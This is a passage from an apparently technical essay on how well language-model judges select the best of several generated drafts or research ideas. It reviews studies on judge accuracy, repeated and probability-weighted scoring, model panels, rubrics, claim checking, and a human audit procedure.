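With $\rho_1 = 0.6$ and $\rho_2 = 0.2$, this is 0.12, and the best of 200 ideas would be only a third of a standard deviation better than a random one. A judge that matched the reviewers perfectly would raise the gain to 0.55 standard deviations. Past a certain point, making the judge agree more closely with reviewers isn't worth the effort, because the reviewers' own ability to predict how ideas will turn out limits the gain.

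The same applies to human judgments. The first author's picks scored 0.49 points higher than the judge's, but these were proposal scores, which failed to predict the outcome. Reviewers in the first study also gave feasibility almost no weight. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.10 with feasibility. A judge trained to imitate those scores would learn to prefer exciting ideas regardless of feasibility.

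### Conflicting results from 2026

Newer studies with newer judges seem to disagree about how well models evaluate research ideas. The largest, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gave 14 language models and five agent designs the same sets of titles and abstracts and asked each for a research proposal. Then 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 pairwise comparisons of the proposals. When 14 models judged the same pairs, their accuracy ranged from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Chen and colleagues conclude that model judges cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences.

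The results for GPT-6 Astra in *InsightPro* and for GPT-5.5 in *The Alien Space of Science* look better, because both judges agreed with experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. The three studies compare like this:

| | Chen and colleagues | *InsightPro* | *The Alien Space of Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Proposals | Proposals | Reports after automated experiments |
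| Experts | 105 | 3 | 50 |
| Sample | Over 6,000 pairs | 72 ideas | 10 pairs |
| Measure | Share of pairs | Correlation | Share of pairs |
| Judge with experts | 59.5% to 72.6% | 0.59 (best judge) | 68% |
| Experts with each other | 56.8% | 0.57 | 58% |

Much of the conflict disappears when the results are on one scale. In the bell-curve model, a correlation of 0.59 corresponds to getting 70% of pairs right, slightly below the best judge in Ideation Arena. The conclusions differ mainly because Chen and colleagues measure the judges against perfect agreement, while *InsightPro* measures them against the agreement between experts. All 14 judges in Ideation Arena would pass by the standard *InsightPro* uses.

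That would be too generous, because the 56.8% probably understates how much the experts agreed. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. If every vote had named a winner, 56.8% agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.14. Both figures can be right only if ties were common, and ties lower the percentage without showing that experts wanted different winners.

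The comparison in *InsightPro* is also fragile. With 72 ideas, a difference of 0.02 between two correlations could easily be due to chance. And if the judge's correlation of 0.59 is with the average of the three experts, its correlation with a single expert would be about 0.50, somewhat below the experts' 0.57. In the third study, five people judged each of the ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% is 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Those participants and the judge could also read what the experiments had found, which made their task easier than choosing among proposals.

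### Better systems or better ideas

A more serious problem for search is that the pairs in Ideation Arena always come from two different systems. Chen and colleagues rank the systems by Elo rating, a method from chess in which the difference $d$ between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}} .$$

The ratings run from 675 to 1,294, so the top system should beat the bottom one 97% of the time. The weakest systems wrote something closer to an abstract than a proposal, using generic terms and describing no concrete method.

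The published ratings imply that a judge that ignored the ideas and always picked the proposal from the higher-rated system would match the experts about 73% of the time, averaged over all pairs of systems. The best real judge's accuracy was about the same, at 72.6%, so it doesn't show that the judge can pick the better of two ideas from the same system, as best-of-N requires.

GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 ideas in *InsightPro*, which is closer to an ordinary search. But it followed six workflows and the ideas covered 12 research areas, so the 0.59 correlation wasn't measured among ideas for a single prompt.

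*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) comes closer to the right test because it had language models rank proposals that address the same research question. The models agreed with a human panel's ranking less than individual reviewers did. GPT-4.1 did best overall, and some models gave scores close to the panel's average but ranked the proposals in the wrong order. The reviewers may have had an advantage if their own rankings counted towards the panel's. Stronger models could also change the result.

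Across the studies, judges were weakest on the criteria that matter most for carrying out an idea. In Ideation Arena, judges were 55% to 65% accurate on feasibility, and every judge was less accurate on feasibility than on overall quality. In *InsightPro*, experts and judges alike agreed least on soundness, meaning whether the core argument holds.

Soundness scores also depend on how much detail a proposal gives. *InsightPro* expanded short proposals from its multi-agent workflow without changing the core idea, and the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of five, while scores for the importance of the problem fell slightly. Experts may have a similar weakness, since their overall ratings in Ideation Arena followed specificity especially closely. As with length, the simplest remedy is to write all the proposals at the same level of detail before judging them.

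Using more computation on ideas had mixed results. An agent design called AI-Researcher raised DeepSeek V3.2's rating by 177 points, enough to beat the plain model about 73% of the time, but it used nearly seven times as many tokens. Another design, ResearchAgent, used eight times as many and lowered the rating by 189 points. Chen and colleagues had switched off the agents' literature search to keep the comparison fair, so some designs may do better in normal use.

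### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe, makes a tournament the centre of a working research tool. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. Several copies of Google's Gemini model then work on it in different roles:

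1. One proposes hypotheses, drawing on the literature and on simulated debates between scientists.
2. One reviews them, using web search to catch ideas that only seem new or plausible.
3. One compares hypotheses in pairs and updates an Elo rating for each.
4. One rewrites and combines hypotheses to improve them.
5. One looks for patterns in the wins and losses and passes them on to the others.

The cycle repeats as long as the computing budget allows, and the scientist can add ideas or criticism as it runs. The judge's rankings improved and its position bias fell when it staged a debate between two hypotheses before choosing a winner.

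Gottweis and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the process works. Over 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising with more computation and showed no sign of levelling off. This evidence is circular on its own, because the same tournament produces both the ratings and the feedback that shapes later hypotheses. The ratings could be rising because the science is improving or only because the hypotheses are becoming more likely to win comparisons. A test on questions with known answers is more informative, and it found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. But a judge that can recognise a correct answer may still be unable to predict which of two untested hypotheses will hold up.

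Experts also rated outputs for 11 biomedical problems without knowing which system had produced them. They gave Co-Scientist the highest scores for novelty and impact and preferred it to the other AI systems. This supports the system as a whole but doesn't test its ranking of hypotheses. To test that, experts would have to compare its high-rated hypotheses with its low-rated ones.

The most impressive evidence comes from laboratories. Several of the suggested drugs and drug combinations killed leukaemia cells in a dish at realistic doses, and some proposed targets for liver fibrosis worked in lab-grown liver tissue. Scientists took part in all three of the paper's biomedical case studies, and for the leukaemia drugs they also helped decide which suggestions to test. The tournament helped only if the drugs it rated highly work more often than those it rated poorly, and the reported experiments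 weren't designed to test this. They do show that the system can produce ideas worth testing, which is valuable.

*CytoCoScientist* (2026) shortens the wait between choosing an idea and learning whether it was right. In each round, a language model compares hypotheses in pairs, Elo ratings pick the top four, and the system tests those four on existing patient data. It records each prediction before analyzing the data and reports results that go in the opposite direction. The system tests only the hypotheses that this tournament selects. Because these tests are quick, it could also test a few randomly chosen hypotheses each round, which would be enough to measure over time how much the tournament adds.

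### Judges trained on results

If reviewers' impressions are a poor guide to results, one option is to train a judge on the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI papers and recorded which one did better on a majority of at least three benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. The trained model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

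Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and o3 did no better than guessing. However, a prediction counted only if it stayed the same when the two ideas swapped places, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. The untrained models may have had some ability that position bias hid. Training on outcomes alone worked, but training the model to write out its reasoning first left it at 48%.

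Wen and colleagues checked whether the model reached 77% by picking the newer idea in each pair. That could have worked well, because both ideas come from the same paper, and papers usually report that their new method beats older ones. But accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead the model to choose them, though it had a slight bias towards longer descriptions.

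They also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs from natural-language processing, the field that studies language models. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system. The difference is seven pairs, which could be due to chance. The researchers' votes were no better than guessing, which fits the execution study's finding that reviewers' scores for proposals barely predicted results.

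*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models (8 billion parameters), using results from public leaderboards. In both projects, the models learn from published work, where authors have already dropped most of the ideas that failed. Freshly generated ideas include many more failures, and the ideas all come from one source.

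The closest test to that situation used 35 ideas that researchers had carried out but not published, including some written by an AI agent. On these, Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6% of the time. In the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.41 with the measured outcome, so picking the best of eight ideas would gain about 0.6 standard deviations. The sample is small, and the method that scores best on benchmarks isn't always the most valuable. But 0.41 is well above any correlation Si and colleagues found between reviewers' scores for a proposal and its scores after execution.

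## Ways to make a judge a better selector

A judge can pick a poor draft because its scores vary from run to run or are too coarse, its preferences are odd, its criteria are vague, or it lacks a fact it needs. Each fault has its own remedy. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies by measuring the judge's accuracy or consistency. None of the tests below asked people whether they preferred the open-ended text the improved judge selected, so the evidence on this point is indirect.

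### Judging more than once

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, a single verdict had an 86.6% chance of matching the judge's own majority across all 50. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised this to about 90%, and taking the majority of 11 raised it to 95%.

Those averages combine two different groups of pairs. On about half the pairs, the verdict almost never changed. On the other 15, which were mostly coding, writing and reasoning tasks, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough to reach 95%. Eight drafts of one story by one model are probably more like the second group.

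Matching the 50-trial verdict shows only that the judge has settled on an opinion. To see what averaging does for accuracy, split the score that a judge gives a draft into three parts:

$$S = q + b + e .$$

Here $q$ is the draft's quality, $b$ is an error that the judge repeats every time it reads the draft, and $e$ is noise that changes with every run. If the three parts are unrelated, with variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average of $k$ scores has a correlation with quality of

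$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/k}} .$$

Suppose quality accounts for 25% of the variance in a judge's scores, repeated error for 30% and noise for 45%. (The last figure is close to the 44.7% that Yagubyan found for marks out of ten, though that was across different questions.) With eight drafts and a quality spread of one point, the results are:

| Judgments averaged | Correlation with quality | Gain in points |
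|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.96 |

Averaging three judgments gives more than half of the possible improvement. The correlation can't rise above 0.67 because averaging doesn't shrink $b$. If the judge overrates profound-sounding last lines, a garage story with such a line gets the same undeserved bonus in every run, so the average includes the full bonus.

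Setting the judge's temperature to zero takes less compute than repeating the judgment. In Yagubyan's tests, it cut the rate of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. A judge that answers with a single word then always gives its most probable answer, much as a majority vote over many runs would. For marks, however, the most probable answer leaves out useful information.

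Yagubyan collected no human ratings, so the study can't show whether readers would like the 11-vote winner better than the one-vote winner.

### The probabilities behind a mark

Just before a judge writes its mark, it assigns a probability to every possible mark. Suppose it gives the lathe story a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the story about the letters a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely mark is 7 for both, so they tie. Weighting each mark by its probability gives averages of 7.4 and 6.2, which separate the two stories. One call to the judge is enough to compute an average that would otherwise have to be estimated from many one-word marks.

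Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average of a judge's distribution over marks with its most likely mark, using pairs of responses with human preference labels. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o marked each response separately from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation first, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

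Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely marks tied on 35% of the pairs, and the average mark was higher for the right response on 69% of those.

Asking the judge to reason before it marks can undo some of this benefit. Once the judge has written an argument for a 7, it puts nearly all the probability on 7, so the probabilities add little information. When responses were marked separately on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the average mark, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely mark. The smaller judges still needed to reason when they had to name the better of two responses outright.

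This remedy costs the least if the model provider reveals the probabilities. The labels came from people, which is encouraging, but most of the pairs compared outputs from different models. Nobody used the method to select a story and then asked readers about it.

### Finer scales and hidden judgments

A finer scale gives the judge no new information about the draft, and it doesn't reliably prevent ties. When Wang and colleagues replaced the nine-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most likely marks tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%, and their accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama tied less often but was no more accurate on that test.

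*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found something similar for judges that check a response against a list of criteria. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of marking it true or false, reduced ties in all eight settings. But it made the stronger judge less accurate in all four of its settings, measured against the majority verdict of three larger models. Models trained on the finer ratings still did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. A slightly less accurate signal can apparently be more useful if it separates more responses, which also matters for best-of-N.

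A more ambitious approach ignores the score the judge gives and estimates quality from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) trained simple classifiers called probes on these activations and argued that the activations contain finer distinctions than the output probabilities do.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested the idea against existing ratings by human experts. Their two judges, a Gemma and a Qwen model, scored the same 1,600 news summaries that Narayanan used. The researchers trained probes to predict the experts' ratings on 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320. The table gives agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

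| Criterion | Gemma: stated score | Gemma: probe | Qwen: stated score | Qwen: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes won in seven of eight cases, though the margins for relevance could be due to chance. The prompt may have caused part of the striking fluency result, because it included an instruction for the judges to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case.

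The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings, unlike the stated scores. Fitting the stated scores in a similar way narrowed the gap but did not close it. Summaries of the same article, or by the same system, could also appear in both the training and the test set. A probe might therefore have learned to recognise good systems, which would not help it choose among eight drafts from one model.

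Haldar and colleagues propose using probes to diagnose a judge, not to replace its score, and they did not test whether probes select better outputs. The method requires a model whose activations the user can read and many human ratings. Someone with that many ratings could train a judge on them instead.

### Panels of different models

Running the same judge repeatedly can't remove its biases, but a second model might not share them. A panel combines judgments from several models in the hope that their errors differ and cancel out.

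Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this is true for nine models from seven families. Most of the tests used short reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. On the first dataset $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Five judges would be worth nearly 2.0, and an unlimited number only 2.6.

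Roughly the same arithmetic applies to scores. If nine judges each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.87, and the gain from eight drafts is 1.23 points. With 2.2 effective votes, the correlation is 0.65 and the gain is 0.92 points, still well above the 0.71 points from one judge.

Real judges aren't equally good, however, and weak ones can outvote a strong one. On Kohli's three reasoning datasets, the panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. On RewardBench, where judges chose the better of two responses, the panel scored 92.7% and the best single judge 95.5%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes barely helped. But a user needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best, and without them a panel at least avoids the risk of picking a weak one.

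Combining models from different developers helps less than one would expect. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The pair with the most strongly correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

A panel's composition still affects family preference. Awuni and colleagues found that it changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. In their human check, the most relevant one, the panel agreed with the annotators on 57.1% of the 266 pairs where both annotators gave the same verdict. Always giving the most common answer would have matched 42.1%. The judges were older open models, and newer ones may do better.

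Even an ideal panel of judges would select only for the tastes its members share. Someone who dislikes sentimental endings gains more by saying so in the prompt than by adding eight more judges.

### Rubrics

"Pick the best story" leaves a judge to decide what "best" means. A rubric replaces this with a list of criteria, each with a weight. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* scores a response by

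$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)},$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight, which is negative for faults. A rubric for the garage story might give 3 for brothers who speak differently from each other, 2 for an ending that follows from the plot, and −2 for a narrator who explains the feelings. A story that meets the first criterion but has the fault scores (3 − 2)/5, or 0.2.

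Rubrics can make judges very consistent. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), 73% of repeated gradings were identical. Reliability averaged 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six, and averaging three passes left the main results unchanged. With a good rubric, repetition and panels apparently have little noise left to remove.

But a consistent judge may not pick well. The best model in that study averaged 0.934, close to the maximum, so the test included few comparisons between two good answers, which make up most of the comparisons in best-of-N. According to the paper, benchmark builders should also expect little signal from free-form writing.

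*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that adding criteria should help if each one favours the better response more often than not and the errors on different criteria aren't too strongly correlated. For example, five criteria that all reward vivid detail would help little more than one. This is the same point Kohli makes about panels, with criteria in place of judges.

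Asking a judge about all of a rubric's criteria in a single call saves compute, but in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced more ties in seven of eight. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list. Judges were most accurate in five of eight settings when they gave the verdict before the explanation, which fits the finding that reasoning first can narrow the range of scores a judge gives.

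*R2-Write* (2026) reports that three judges with rubrics matched human judgment 90.3% of the time on 100 writing tasks, and 89.3% on the creative half. These rates are far higher than the accuracies on pairs of creative texts, but agreeing with a rubric evaluation is a different and probably easier task than predicting which of two good stories a reader will prefer.

The evidence that rubrics improve selection is therefore weaker than the evidence that they improve consistency. The large best-of-N gains on medical and scientific questions don't settle this, because the judges and the grader used the same rubrics. A fair test would have readers choose between the outputs a judge picks with a rubric and those it picks without one.

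### Checking the parts that can be checked

None of these methods helps when the judge lacks a fact it needs, such as whether a drug interacts with alcohol. But it may be possible to look up one claim even when no one can verify the whole answer, and several candidates may depend on that claim. If four of eight replies contain the claim that the drug is safe with alcohol, three contain the opposite claim and one contains neither, a single lookup affects the scores of seven replies.

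Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Draw the candidates and give each a starting score based on how common its answer is.
2. List the checkable claims, and record whether each candidate asserts, denies or ignores each one.
3. Estimate how much each possible check would improve the final choice, and divide by its cost.
4. Run the best check, raise the candidates it supports and lower those it contradicts.
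5. Repeat until the budget runs out or no check seems worthwhile.

In an ideal case, where 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes-or-no claims, checking each claim identifies the right candidate in six checks. Testing whole candidates takes 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of choosing correctly.

The actual gains were small. On four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question, the method beat a plain majority vote by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points. Only two of the four gains were clearly distinguishable from zero.

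Zhang and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that a vision model's checks of individual claims were poor, scoring only 0.50 to 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 means no information. Judging the whole answer scored 0.61 to 0.72, so breaking an answer into parts doesn't automatically make it easier to verify. The second is that selection can't help when none of the candidates is correct, which was the case for 706 of the 1,333 questions that the majority vote got wrong on the hardest set.

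A reliable source, such as a drug database or a search for earlier papers with the same idea, might do much better than a vision model, and seems worth trying for advice and research proposals. For fiction, the only things to check are details like length and whether the brothers keep the same names, which can rule out a faulty draft but not identify a moving one. The experiments used questions with reference answers and did not use readers' preferences.

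### LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies. It averages 20 possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, repeats each judgment eight times, and asks separately about three criteria. For programming agents, the criteria are whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs contain errors.

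In one example, averaging over the probabilities of a judge's possible marks eliminated ties but led to more wrong verdicts. Two agents had each sped up a database query, but only one had properly checked that the results stayed the same. Over 100 evaluations with ordinary marks from 1 to 5, the judge favoured the correct solution 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Averaging over the probabilities of the same five marks favoured the correct solution 69 times and the incorrect one 31 times. With 20 marks, the split was 77 to 23.

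Across many pairs, repeating the judgment 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. A single judgment that used the probabilities was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary marks, so it makes sense to use the probabilities before repeating the judgment. Judging on a single criterion gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and using all three criteria gave 78.3%.

The system also uses fewer comparisons than a full round robin. Each candidate is first compared with two others, appearing first in one comparison and second in the other. Every candidate is then compared with a few leaders from that round. With 20 candidates and two leaders, this takes 57 comparisons instead of 190.

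On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% with one attempt. Using the verifier to pick from five attempts raised this to 86.5%. A perfect pick would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier recovered 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, picking from three models' attempts raised success from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%. The maximum possible was 84.4%, so recovery was 25%. The best of the three models scored 76.8% on its own. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records, success rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

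These gains are solid, especially since the verifier on the two programming benchmarks was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5. But they all come from tasks with a checkable result. The criteria for a working program are clear, while a story can meet every criterion on a list and still be dull. The system hasn't been tested on writing judged by human readers.

### An audit before relying on a judge

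Since published results transfer so poorly from one setting to another, someone deciding whether to use a judge should test it on their own task. A small audit has five steps:

1. Take about 100 real requests and draw at least four drafts for each, from the same generator and with the same settings as the planned search.
2. Have several people of the kind who will read the results rate all the drafts for a request, in random order and without seeing the judge's marks.
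3. Run the judge exactly as planned, with its final prompt, and record its pick. If drafts tie, average their ratings.
4. Compute the gain in points and the recovery.
5. Spend the same compute on one better answer, and have people compare it with the judge's pick.

Let $A$ be the average human rating of all drafts, $P$ that of the judge's picks, and $B$ that of the highest-rated draft for each request. Then

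$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P-A}{B-A} .$$

If $A$ is 6.0, $P$ is 6.5 and $B$ is 7.2, recovery is 42%. This is probably too low, because the highest-rated draft owes part of its rating to luck, which inflates $B$. One correction is to choose the best draft using half the raters and compute $B$ from only the other half's ratings of it. If that lowers $B$ to 6.9, recovery becomes 56%. This is too high, because half the raters will sometimes miss the best draft, so the true value probably lies in between. With 100 requests and four drafts each, the standard error of recovery is roughly ten percentage points.

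The gain in points matters as much as the share of the possible gain that the judge recovers. Recovering 80% of a possible 0.2 points is hardly worth generating eight drafts. Such a small possible gain suggests that increasing the variety of the drafts should come before improving the judge's accuracy.

Human ratings are the expensive part. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, stretch them by combining a few human comparisons with many from model judges. Their method estimates each judge's position bias, finds the ranking that the judges share, and adjusts it to fit the human choices. The theory also shows when to stop relying on the models. In the simplest version, with $N$ items to rank and $n$ human comparisons, the models help as long as

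$$n\,\Delta < \frac{N-2}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ measures how badly the models' shared ranking fits human preferences, as extra prediction loss per comparison. For eight drafts and $\Delta = 0.01$, the models stop helping at about 300 human comparisons. In an audit, it would be safest to leave out the judge under test and its close relatives, because otherwise the judge helps to write its own reference ratings.

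The compute counted in the last step has to include the judging. Writing eight garage stories of about 800 tokens each takes 6,400 tokens. The judge reads about 90,000 tokens of stories to compare every pair in both orders, or about 70,000 to mark each story 11 times. Reading a token takes less compute than writing one, but the compute spent on judging might instead go to a stronger model, longer planning, or a round of specific criticism and revision.

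Beam search with a judge can do worse than generating a single answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a Llama model scored 55.1 on science questions when it answered without search, and between 40.5 and 54.8 with beam search, depending on the judge and the budget.
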